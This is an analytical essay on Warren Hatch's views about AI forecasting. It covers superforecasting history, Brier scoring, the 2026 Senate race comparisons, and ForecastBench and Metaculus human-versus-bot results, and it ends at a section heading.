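# Warren Hatch on AI forecasting and on combining human and machine judgment

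## Warren Hatch, Good Judgment and how forecasts are scored

Warren Hatch is the chief executive of Good Judgment Inc, which sells probability forecasts of political and economic events made by people it certifies as Superforecasters based on their past accuracy. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, he expects machines to forecast very well where data are plentiful and conditions fairly stable, and he lists geopolitics and policy among the hard cases. He has argued since at least 2020 that people and machines should forecast together. Testing his view requires measuring forecast accuracy. That work began years before today's AI systems, in a tournament that the US intelligence agencies paid for.

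Hatch came to forecasting from finance. He has a doctorate in politics from Oxford and worked as an analyst and portfolio manager at Morgan Stanley Investment Management, then as a partner at Catalpa Capital/McAlinden Research, according to Luckbox's *A Superforecaster Looks Ahead*. Around 2011 he read *Expert Political Judgment*, in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock scored experts' predictions over many years. Many experts did worse than chance, and simple statistical rules beat all of them. Hatch looked up Tetlock's website and found a call for volunteers.

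Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’* describes what happened next. Hatch joined an online team, and after a while the researchers moved some of its better members into teams of their own. He copied their habits, writing out his reasons and revising his numbers as news came in, and in the second year he got an invitation to join them. He later became president of the company that grew out of the project. It made him chief executive on 1 October 2019, according to a press release on the blog Eponymous Pickle (2019).

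### The tournament of 2011 to 2015

The sponsor was the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds speculative research for the US intelligence agencies. Its *Aggregative Contingent Estimation* programme aimed to make intelligence forecasts more accurate by finding better ways to collect and combine many people's judgments. In a 2020 interview on the podcast Manifold, Hatch connected the programme with official self-examination over the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken judgments about weapons of mass destruction.

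Each of the five teams could use any method but had to submit a probability for every open question every day. Questions included who would take office as president of Russia in 2012 and whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. Most concerned events between a month and a year away. IARPA also chose questions for which a sensible answer would lie between 10% and 90% (Kokotajlo, 2019, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*), so the tournament provides little evidence about forecasting very rare events.

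Tetlock and his fellow psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Members of the team recall in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* that they had no statistical models for most of the questions, so they relied on the judgment of volunteers. The project collected over a million forecasts on more than 500 events, according to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019).

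The method began with scoring forecasters on their accuracy. At the end of each year, the researchers put the most accurate 2% in elite teams and called them "superforecasters". About 70% of them kept their place from one year to the next, according to Kokotajlo, though many people had expected the group to fall back towards the average. If the ranking had been pure luck, only about 2% would have kept their place.

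The researchers also gave randomly chosen volunteers about an hour of training. It taught them to start from the base rate (how often events of that kind have happened), to average estimates from different sources and to watch for overconfidence. The trained group was more accurate in all four years. The researchers also randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, and those in teams beat those working alone by 23% on average.

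The team then combined the forecasts, a step known as aggregation. Mellers and colleagues write that their best formula averaged the forecasts as odds and then pushed the result away from 50%. Suppose three people give an event 70%, 75% and 80%. Their odds are 2.33, 3 and 4 to 1, and the geometric mean of those is 3.04, which is about 75%. Raising the mean to a power, say 1.5, gives odds of 5.29 to 1, or 84%. The formula makes this push because each person has only some of the relevant information, so the group as a whole has grounds to be more confident than its average member. The team estimated the size of the push from data and gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records. The formula beat a plain average by as much as 60%.

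By the end of its first year, the project had reached the accuracy that IARPA required for the final year, and IARPA later dropped the other teams. Most of the detailed figures come from the project itself, though IARPA set the scoring rule under which it won.

Hatch told Aviva Investors, an asset manager, that teams have the edge over prediction markets "most of the time". (In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs, so the price can serve as a probability.) Tetlock's figures, which Kokotajlo quotes, support this only for teams of superforecasters, people who had already proved unusually good at forecasting. Those teams beat the markets by 15% to 30%. Ordinary teams beat the crowd by about 10%, but markets beat ordinary teams by about 20%.

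### What the word Superforecaster covers

"Superforecaster" is now a registered trademark, and with a capital S it means a forecaster whom Good Judgment has certified. Candidates start on Good Judgment Open, a public website where anyone can answer questions and build up a score. They currently need at least 100 forecasting questions there before the company will consider them. According to Good Judgment's *Who are the Superforecasters?*, a group of Superforecasters discusses a paying client's question on a private platform, and an algorithm combines their numbers into one forecast and updates it daily.

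Hatch means this group process when he says superforecasting is "not simply a synonym" for being good at forecasting. He argues that team members have a reason to share what they know because they want the team to win, whereas traders have a reason to hide useful information or even mislead others. Members with different backgrounds also notice different things. Good Judgment keeps them anonymous to one another so that nobody defers to status. Hatch likes to use the median, the middle forecast, because one person can then state an unusual view without pulling the group's forecast toward it.

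This definition is somewhat loose, because the title applies to individuals but the accuracy that the company advertises is mostly that of groups. The original project found its superforecasters by scoring individuals, and Hatch told Manifold that some of them came from the volunteers who worked entirely alone. The skill doesn't depend on the company either. Konstantinos Nikolopoulos of Durham University Business School told Popular Science that he ran a smaller contest with 314 people over nine months and found two forecasters of that standard. He thinks that most organisations could do the same in-house.

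The distinction matters most for Metaculus, another forecasting platform, which pays forecasters with strong records there and calls them Pros. Several of the contests between people and AI systems have used Metaculus Pros. Hatch respects their work but says they are not Superforecasters, and he is right that they don't hold that title. An AI system that beats the Pros has therefore not necessarily beaten the Superforecasters, though the Superforecasters might not have done any better on the same questions.

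Good Judgment has a commercial interest in these arguments. It sells human forecasts, consulting and training, owns the trademark, and is building its own AI tools. Companies that sell AI forecasts have the opposite interest, since they gain from any finding that machines have caught up. Tetlock has a tie to a third source of forecasts, prediction markets. He joined the board of one, ForecastEx, in January 2026, as announced in Interactive Brokers' *ForecastEx Appoints Renowned Forecaster Dr. Philip Tetlock to Board of Directors* (2026).

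### The Brier score

Nearly every accuracy claim in this field is based on the Brier score. The score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

Squaring penalizes confident errors heavily. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Squaring also means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the true chance is q but reports p. The expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero only when p = q. The second term doesn't depend on the forecast. It measures how uncertain the event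 is, and is 0.25 for a coin toss but less than 0.05 for an event with a 95% chance. An average forecaster with easy questions can therefore get a better score than an excellent one with hard questions, so scores from different sets of questions can't be compared directly.

To score well, a forecaster needs calibration and discrimination. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Discrimination is the willingness to move away from 50% when the evidence allows it. Hatch told Manifold that about half of ordinary forecasters' probabilities fall between 35% and 65%, while half of superforecasters' fall below 15% or above 85%, and superforecasters stay calibrated at those extremes. In the tournament, superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days before an event than ordinary forecasters were 100 days before.

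The tournament used an older version of the score, which adds up the squared gaps for both outcomes, "yes" and "no", and so is twice as high on a two-way question. If a forecaster gives 60% to an event that then happens, the score is 0.16 on the modern scale and 0.32 on the old one. The best individual in the tournament's second year scored 0.14 on the old scale, so that score should not be compared directly with the ones below.

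### The Senate races of November 2026

Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), published the day after the US midterm elections, compares the Superforecasters' probabilities for 16 Senate races as of 2 November, the eve of the vote, with prices on the prediction market Polymarket. The Superforecasters' average score was 0.086 and Polymarket's was 0.101.

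Iowa was the only race in which the Superforecasters and Polymarket favoured different candidates. The Superforecasters gave the Democrat, Josh Turek, a 52% chance, and Polymarket gave him 43%. He won, so their scores are (1 − 0.52)² = 0.230 and (1 − 0.43)² = 0.325. The same calculation works for the other races in which the company published both figures and the Superforecasters came closer, because Democrats won all of them.

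| Race | Superforecasters' chance for the winner | Polymarket's chance for the winner | Superforecasters' Brier score | Polymarket's Brier score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 52% | 43% | 0.230 | 0.325 | 0.095 |
| South Carolina | 30% | 26% | 0.490 | 0.548 | 0.058 |
| Ohio | 85% | 74% | 0.023 | 0.068 | 0.045 |
| Michigan | 84% | 75% | 0.026 | 0.063 | 0.037 |
| Kansas | 55% | 53% | 0.203 | 0.221 | 0.018 |

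The averages of 0.086 and 0.101 assumed that the Democrat Mary Peltola would win Alaska, where counting was still going on. Had she lost, they would have been 0.108 and 0.130. These two pairs of numbers imply that the Superforecasters gave Peltola about a 68% chance and Polymarket about 73%, so the market was closer there. The averages did not change, because Peltola won. *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified* (Gooding, 2026) reports that Alaska certified the result on 23 November with Peltola on 50.1% of first-choice votes, so the state did not need to count second choices.

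These results don't show a great deal. An average lead of 0.015 per race over 16 races is a total of 0.24. The five races in the table add up to slightly more than that, so the other eleven roughly cancel out. Iowa accounts for about two-fifths of the lead. If Turek had lost there, the average lead would have shrunk from 0.015 to about 0.004.

The races were not independent tests either, because Senate contests tend to swing together. In all five, the Superforecasters were more optimistic about the Democrats than the market was. This helped them in a year when the Democrats did well, but the same lean might have hurt them in all five races if the Republicans had done well instead.

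Beating Polymarket was also not rare in 2026. Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, reports that his polling-based model beat Polymarket on individual Senate races on 92 of 95 days. He, too, was grading his own forecasts, but he concedes that very small differences in modelling could have changed the order of his ranking of forecasters on control of the House.

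The timing does count in the Superforecasters' favour, because Good Judgment took its snapshot when Polymarket should have been hardest to beat. Hatch told Aviva Investors that markets tend to have an edge in the last week or month before a question closes. A New York Times analysis quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) found a similar pattern in this election, with the markets doing no better than polling-based forecasts for most of the race and improving as election day approached. A week before the snapshot, the difference in Kansas was much wider, with the eventual winner at 52% among the Superforecasters and 38% on Polymarket.

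Good Judgment entered no AI system in the comparison, so none of this tested AI. Hatch says ForecastBench is the only leaderboard that compares AI forecasts with those of Superforecasters, and he disputes what it can show.

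## Which questions Hatch thinks AI can and cannot forecast

Along with his doubts about leaderboards, Hatch has a view about which questions suit machines. He has held it in some form since at least late 2024 and has narrowed it as AI systems have improved.

### How the view changed

Hatch gave the first version, which was about experts as much as AI, to the podcast host Lynn Thoman in *The Science and Skill of Superforecasting*, shortly after the 2024 US election. He said that experts and AI both work with models, and that people build models from "backward looking data". The models work well in calm periods but badly when conditions change quickly, and experts are slow to notice because their models filter out the small changes that are undermining them. His example was early 2020, when many experts expected the world to contain COVID-19. He said Good Judgment's forecasters did much better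 at judging how fast the virus would spread, and expected a vaccine far earlier than the experts did. He still wanted to use models, but to rely on them less in turbulent times.

Hatch also told Thoman that people were still forecasting better than AI overall. Booth's *British AI beats human experts in contest to predict future* (2025), published in the Guardian that September, reports that an AI system came eighth in a forecasting contest. Hatch told the newspaper that AI would excel at some kinds of question, "like monthly inflation rates", but that people keep an advantage where data are sparse and the question takes more judgment. In *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds*, Dan Gardner quotes the remark and suspects that Hatch is right, but admits that he may be biased because he wrote *Superforecasting* with Tetlock.

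Hatch told the New York Times in February 2026 that "machines are backward looking by definition" when data are sparse and the environment is in flux, and he expects there to still be room for people in those conditions. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, from his company Good Judgment, quotes this remark and cites a survey in which many forecasters divided questions in much the same way. In an essay in summer 2026, Hatch listed geopolitics, policy, emerging technology, institutional behaviour and strategic risk as the hard cases.

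Hatch has divided questions by data and stability throughout. But his argument no longer includes experts, so what was a warning about rigid models is now a statement about machines. He has also become more careful about the evidence. In 2025 he told the Guardian, as a fact, that people still forecast better than AI on questions with little data. In the essay, he says that nobody has run a head-to-head contest on the hard cases, so "anyone declaring a winner today is guessing", which would make his claim to the Guardian a guess too.

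### Why sparse data might favour people

The reasoning is roughly that a model learns regularities from past cases, and these regularities are a good guide if there are many cases and the same forces are still at work. When a question has few precedents, or conditions have changed since those precedents, people should forecast better because they can think about what the actors want and what constrains them.

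Monthly inflation is an easy case for a machine. There are hundreds of past figures from which to count how often the rate rose by a given amount, and each forecast can be checked within weeks. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* puts interest rates, share prices and temperatures in the same class.

By contrast, there was very little to count when Hatch and Thoman discussed whether the incoming Trump administration would impose a blanket tariff. The closest modern precedent was a 10% surcharge that President Nixon put on imports in 1971. Forecasters had to judge how serious Trump was, who would get the important posts and which industries might win exemptions. Hatch said that his forecasters initially put the chance at about 10% and thought tariffs on particular goods and countries more likely. In April 2025 Trump announced a 10% tariff on goods from nearly every country,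 with exemptions for Canada, Mexico and some products. That doesn't discredit the forecasters, because one in ten events with a 10% chance should happen, and the exemptions make it debatable whether the tariff was a blanket one. Still, Hatch expects human reasoning about incentives to help with this sort of question, and here it seems to have misled the forecasters.

Hatch's list of subjects is only a rough guide, because one subject can contain both kinds of question. Good Judgment points out that a question about the number of casualties in an ongoing war has a lot in common with one about a data series.

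Interest rate decisions by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, fall somewhere in between. They have a long record and a market that bets on them, but a committee makes them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes a Financial Times test of an AI system on these decisions from November 2024 onwards. The AI only matched the market, and its written reasons showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Before the Fed cut rates in September 2025, the Superforecasters were certain of a cut, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was for a time below 90%. This is weak evidence that the Superforecasters had better judgment, since a forecast of 92% would have scored 0.0064 on the Brier scale, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst score. The Superforecasters would have scored 1 if the Fed had held rates.

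The same post gives a better example of human judgment. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices shifted to imply that the Fed would stop raising rates. The Superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, because the Fed had given no such signal, and they were right. Good Judgment argues that an AI anchored to market prices "structurally cannot" hold steady like this. That is true of a system that follows the market, but developers choose what data a system uses and how much weight it gives to prices.

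### Are only machines backward looking?

The weak step in Hatch's argument is the phrase "backward looking by definition", because people also learn only from the past. Hatch's own first piece of advice to forecasters is to start from the base rate, which comes from past events. The forecasters who did well on COVID-19 did so by drawing better lessons from much the same past.

A language model has no information about events after its training data end unless it gets that information from another source. But a forecasting bot, an AI system that answers questions without human help, usually includes a program that searches for news. Scott Alexander tried a bot from the company FutureSearch for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026). It read 16 websites in the first two minutes and cited 212 sources in its answer. Robert de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines*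 (2026) describes a bot that worked through Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another, about the Pope's travel plans.

Hatch could instead mean that machines apply old patterns to new conditions. But he made the same complaint about the pandemic experts, who were human. So he would have to be claiming that people generalise better than machines from limited experience to an unfamiliar situation. That may well be true, but it has to be shown by results and can't be settled by a definition.

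The results so far support Hatch's division better than his view that people will stay ahead. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, asked language models about events after their training data ended and found that accuracy varied sharply with the subject and framing of the question. On ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's running benchmark, AI caught up with the Superforecaster baseline in May 2026 on dataset questions, which come from time series such as share prices. By July one system also ranked above the baseline on market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. AI did catch up first on the data-rich questions, as Hatch would expect, but only by about two months.

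Good Judgment replies that many market questions are really data questions. One was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and another was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. This objection is fair against ForecastBench but less convincing against Metaculus, whose questions for comparing people with AI are mostly geopolitical, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*. On Metaculus, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found the Pros ahead of the best bots by a margin far too small to be statistically significant. Those questions are short-term, and the Pros are not Superforecasters as a group. But top human forecasters and bots have now forecast the same political questions, and the human advantage on them is at best small.

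### Choosing and wording the question

Hatch's second argument is that getting the question right is "half the work", as he told Thoman. This argument doesn't depend on who forecasts better. Everyone should understand the question the same way, the answer should be useful to somebody, and everyone should be able to agree on what happened once the date has passed.

He gave an example from the first year or so of the IARPA tournament, when the government wrote its own questions. One was whether construction would begin on a canal through Nicaragua that a businessman in Hong Kong was planning to build. The question didn't define construction, so roads through the jungle might have counted, or even just a ceremony. In the end, the only digging was with a golden shovel, and forecasters who agreed completely about what would happen could still have disagreed about the answer. Good Judgment now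 has a question writer with legal training who sets out in advance how each question will resolve in different circumstances, almost like a small contract.

A leaderboard starts from finished questions, so it doesn't measure how well AI writes them. Good Judgment, which sells question writing as a service, says that AI systems did this badly in its own trials. They wrongly assumed that certain data existed, wrote ambiguous rules for deciding the outcome and missed the political context that would make a question useful. Ryan Adler, who leads the company's question team, writes in *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions* that he is certain some models will improve. He thinks a specialised program will probably rival his team before Halley's Comet returns in 2061. Good Judgment already uses AI to help generate questions.

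Wording a question is probably easier to automate than choosing one, which takes some idea of what matters. Gardner thinks choosing questions will become more valuable as AI makes answers easier to get. Suppose someone had asked on 1 September 2001 whether terrorists would carry out major attacks in the United States within six months. Any sensible forecast would have been very low and would have told the reader little. The question itself would have been valuable because few people had terrorism in mind, whereas two weeks later everyone was asking it and only the answer mattered.

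Alexander argues that careful wording matters less for an AI forecaster than for a prediction market. Traders make money by exploiting loopholes in a market's rules. An AI forecaster has no money at stake, so a user can just explain what they mean. That may be good enough for a private decision, but it makes the forecast harder to score afterwards, and without scores nobody knows whether the forecaster deserves trust.

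Hatch is right that writing good questions matters and that leaderboards leave it out. He has identified a job for people alongside the machines, but this doesn't show that people forecast better. Once a person has written a good question, a bot may answer it as well as anyone.

### The case for the machines

In July, Alexander based his case on the trend, the cost and the speed. On a scale derived from Metaculus results, he put the best bots about five points behind the Pros and gaining 0.9 points a month, at which rate they would catch up in roughly six months. Similarly, Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026) reports that Tetlock said at a June panel that AI may soon be close to the best humans or beyond them.

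For his test, Alexander asked how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's bot answered 7% after five minutes, for $8. A bot from another company, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Their agreement doesn't make them right, and nobody can score them until 2040. But Alexander estimates that a human team would have taken weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. For most questions, then, the realistic alternative to a machine forecast is no forecast, so a small human edge in accuracy won't matter much to someone who wouldn't have hired a human team anyway.

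On accuracy, Alexander was closer to Hatch than his title suggests. If forced to guess, he put the bots very slightly ahead in finance and people very slightly ahead in everything else. By November he had changed his view, writing in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions and that the open problems lie elsewhere. One is conditional forecasting, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still worse at this than top superforecasters. Another is progress in AI itself, which people and machines have both repeatedly underestimated. In the summer they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year, and it has since solved one. Hatch lists emerging technology as a hard case,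 and it is, but people have shown no clear advantage over AI there.

De Neufville's change of mind bears more directly on Hatch's argument. In 2025 he wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. A year later he thought they were close. He still thinks that AI has worse judgment than people, who learn from living how things tend to go, but he now thinks judgment matters less. He argues that people often use it as a shortcut for analysis that would take them too long, and that a bot can do in half an hour what would take him a week. If so, some data look sparse only because nobody has had time to collect them. The Ethiopian election results, for example, were public, but using them took patience and the ability to read Amharic. A bot's speed can't help where there are no precedents, and de Neufville concedes that bots are sometimes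 overconfident and miss connections that other forecasters would make. He also discloses that he has been working with Preseen, whose bot read the Ethiopian results.

In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two sceptics about rapid AI progress, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, especially humans who work in teams with simple automated tools. They argue that much of the error is "irreducible" because the events are partly random, and that people are already close to the limit of possible accuracy.

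The Brier score illustrates their point. If an event has a true chance of 30%, even a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Someone who says 35% expects 0.2125. A machine that knew the exact probability would score only 0.0025 better, and telling the two apart would take a very large number of questions. But this reasoning supports a tie more than a human edge, because if people are near the limit, a machine that also gets there will match them at a much lower price.

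It is unclear whether people are near the limit. Daniel Reeves, who thinks they may be, co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% to 6% on sports results and film revenues. Alexander replies on Astral Codex Ten that sports leagues use salary caps and draft systems to keep their games unpredictable. On Metaculus, the Pros beat a forecaster who always answers 50% by 0.13 Brier points, compared with 0.04 for prediction markets in the sports data, so politics seems to leave more room for skill. Alexander puts the odds at about 70 to 30 that AI will go far beyond the best humans, but even then he expects modest gains. If a market stood at 50% on an event that was going to happen, his hypothetical best AI would on average forecast between 54% and 62%, though he admits that some of the arithmetic is guesswork.

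## Whether AI has matched the Superforecasters

Most of the evidence on whether AI has matched the Superforecasters comes from two ongoing comparisons. ForecastBench compares AI systems with Superforecasters, but the two groups have answered different questions. On Metaculus, people and bots answer the same questions, but the people are the site's own Pros. Hatch accepts neither as a fair test of AI against his forecasters and has proposed his own contest.

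### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, puts a new set of questions to AI systems every two weeks. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an outside analysis of the benchmark's code and data, reports that each set has 250 dataset questions and 250 market questions. A program writes the dataset questions from templates, using data series on subjects such as armed conflict, the economy and share prices. The market questions come from Metaculus, Polymarket, Manifold and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Epoch AI points out that a model can't have seen the answers in training, because the outcomes are still unknown.

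The Superforecasters took part only once, on 21 July 2024, when 39 of them gave forecasts. The institute still uses their median as its baseline. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) reports that the expert forecasters beat the best language model at the time on 200 questions, with a p-value of 0.01. Today's AI systems have answered none of those questions, so the institute has to correct for any difference in difficulty between the two sets of questions.

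For market questions, the main leaderboard uses the market's error as the measure of difficulty and subtracts it from the forecaster's error. If the market gives an event 70% on the day forecasts are due and the event happens, the market's squared error is 0.09. A forecaster who said 80% has a squared error of 0.04, for an adjusted score of 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. A negative score means the forecaster beat the market. Dominus calculates that on the 57 market questions that had resolved by August 2026, the Superforecasters had an average squared error of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003, which gives the Superforecasters an adjusted score of −0.0173. A system from the company Cassi AI scored −0.0220 on its own questions.

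Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from how well AI models did on them. It drops a model from this estimate a year after the model's training cutoff. The link between 2024 and 2026 therefore seems to depend on a chain of models, each overlapping with the next.

The published figures are on a different scale. The institute adds the average difficulty of all the market questions to each adjusted score, takes the square root and converts the result so that a perfect forecaster gets 100 and someone who always answers 50% gets 50. For the Superforecasters in August, the sum was −0.0173 + 0.0769 = 0.0596, which gives a score of 75.6. Cassi scored 76.6. The overall score is the plain average of the market and dataset scores.

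### From a clear human lead to a near tie

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, which announced an update to the benchmark, quoted two guesses about when AI would match top human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver said 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two.

In February 2026 Superforecasters were still ahead of AI. Good Judgment wrote that they were "almost 50% more accurate" than the nearest AI on market questions, and printed the error scores as 0.40 and 0.59. The decimal point is in the wrong place, because even someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. The company's April post gives 0.039 and 0.059, so the February figures must have been 0.040 and 0.059. The AI's error was then 48% larger than the Superforecasters' (0.059 ÷ 0.040 = 1.475), which means the Superforecasters' error was 32% smaller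 than the AI's.

Even the corrected percentage depends on the constant that the institute adds to everyone's score. The constant was about 0.056 in April and rose to 0.077 by August because the newer questions were harder. With the August constant and the same forecasts, April's gap of 0.020 would have made the AI's error 33% larger instead of 50%.

The Superforecasters lost their lead quickly after that. In March, four Google DeepMind models ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions, though most of the models soon fell back. AI matched the Superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and by mid-July, 17 submissions were above them on the preliminary leaderboard. According to Dominus, Cassi first passed the Superforecasters on market questions on 29 June. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news on each, collects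 forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives overall scores of 68.9 for the Superforecasters and 68.8 for the best AI.

The institute calls this parity. It reported a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi, which means that if Cassi and the Superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would put the Superforecasters at least this far ahead about 41% of the time. The data therefore establish neither a difference nor equality. Six heads in ten coin tosses gives a similar p-value, 0.38. That result is common with a fair coin, but it is even more likely with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time.

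The range of true gaps that would fit the data is a better guide. Dominus gives a margin of error for each adjusted market score. When the two margins are combined, the true gap could be anything from about 0.03 in Cassi's favour to 0.02 in the Superforecasters' favour. For comparison, the Superforecasters lead the market by only 0.017. The institute admits that the margins overlap a great deal and that its results fit parity better than they fit an AI lead.

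### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment answered the July announcement within about a week. It mainly objected that continuously improving machines were being compared with people whose forecasts had stopped in 2024. The institute concedes that its extrapolation "grows less reliable over time" and planned a new round with Superforecasters for autumn 2026. Harford wrote that the institute was gathering more human forecasts, but on 19 November Alexander was still citing the July results. The old baseline could favour the people, if markets have become more accurate since 2024 and are now harder to beat, or the machines, if Superforecasters have improved, perhaps by using AI.

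The lack of shared questions, which the institute confirmed to Hatch, is a more basic problem. The difficulty correction is fair only if a forecaster's lead over the market is about the same on easy and hard questions. Dominus found that it isn't, because forecasters do best against the market when its price is close to 50%. But adjusting for the mix of questions the Superforecasters answered moved their score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179, so this bias is tiny. The small sample matters more, because with only 57 resolved market questions, a few surprising outcomes could reverse the order.

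Good Judgment also objects that much of the benchmark consists of data-heavy topics. The institute agrees that AI may have an advantage on dataset questions and considers market questions a better test in some ways, but the two kinds count equally in the overall score. Good Judgment suspects that AI systems lean on the market prices that ForecastBench gives them, since one model's forecasts, GPT-4.5's, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus's figures show that the price greatly helps the institute's own test models, which scored 51.5 on market questions without it and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. The figures don't show how other systems use the price. Only 77 of 531 sets of forecasts had a correlation above 0.95 with market prices, and even a close match doesn't prove copying. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market.

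Copying market prices can't explain Cassi's score, because a copied price scores no better than the market. The Superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. But the market questions mostly measure how well a forecaster can improve on an existing price, and half of those prices were within five points of 0% or 100%. Results on these questions are therefore weak evidence about questions that no market covers, which are often the ones a client would pay for.

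The number of entries also makes it more likely that some system will pass the baseline by luck. If 20 independent systems each had a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would pass would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Real entries aren't independent, because they answer many of the same questions with similar models, but there are hundreds of them. The institute makes new systems wait 50 days before they join the main leaderboard, which gives early luck time to fade but doesn't remove the problem.

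Dominus found that no entry demonstrably beats the market after a correction for 527 tests. Cassi and the Superforecasters come closest, and Dominus exempts both from the correction because other people had already singled them out. The exemption is fair for the Superforecasters, who were the baseline from the start, but too generous to Cassi, which the institute singled out because it had ranked first.

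The Superforecasters in the baseline worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, whereas Good Judgment's clients pay for forecasts that a group discusses and revises. No statistical correction can make up for the missing teamwork. The institute calls its baseline only "a human reference point". Taking a median captures some of the benefit of a group, but an AI that matches that median hasn't necessarily matched the service Good Judgment sells. The company says it hasn't found a language model that equals the Superforecasters in its client work, though it admits that the sample is small.

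### The survey and the word "bullish"

Some of these objections came from Superforecasters who answered the institute's survey, published on 23 February 2026. The institute asked when AI would beat the Superforecaster baseline on ForecastBench. The median answer was 2028 among Superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. The institute called the Superforecasters "the most bullish group" on automated forecasting.

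Good Judgment replied that "bullish" was the wrong word, because many people who gave early dates also thought the milestone would mean little. The word describes the dates accurately but misrepresents what the respondents thought AI would have achieved. The institute's summary mentioned that people disagreed about the milestone's significance but left out their reasons, which were in the full report.

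One Superforecaster expected the last bit of improvement to be "brutally hard for AI". The institute announced parity less than five months later. The survey asked about a clear win, which is more than parity, but even the most optimistic group seems to have expected slower progress.

### The Metaculus contests

Metaculus avoids the problem of different questions. In spring 2026, it ran a tournament with 297 scored questions for 173 bots, most of them entered by outside developers, and had ten Pros answer 99 of those questions. It hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots. It picked the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, so that luck on the shared ones couldn't get a bot onto the team. It then compared the two groups' combined forecasts.

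The score is logarithmic, so on a yes-or-no question, −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 82% as much probability as the Pros did. Zero means the two did equally well. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports the scores for the earlier seasons, and Wilson reports those for the summer.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
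| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0, as implied by the p-value |

The bots made no clear progress for four seasons and then closed nearly the whole gap. The summer p-value of 0.935 implies a wider interval than the spring result, so the summer data are compatible with a wider range of real differences in either direction. The higher p-value is therefore not stronger evidence of equality.

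In July Good Judgment quoted Metaculus as saying that the Pros had led every quarterly competition "by a large margin". That fairly described most of the earlier results, but the spring analysis, published in September, made it out of date.

Individual Pros have done better against the bots. In the summer they took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. These rankings use total points, which lowers the rank of bots that skip questions. One of Preseen's bots had the fifth-best average among the leading entrants in the spring but came 15th because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. Metaculus considers the team comparison more rigorous.

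The Metaculus Cup is a looser contest, in which people and bots compete on about fifty questions a season. Preseen's bot came third in the spring. De Neufville reports that on 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, a bot called laertes was first and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville compares such results to exhibition matches. Alexander cites an Economist article of 16 September as evidence that AI equals or beats top humans in the Cup. The article's title, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, makes a weaker claim.

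A high rank in the Cup can also overstate a forecaster's skill. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of the platform's own simple bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring, in the top 3%. Among the 54 entrants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, it also came 33rd, below the middle.

### The contest Hatch wants

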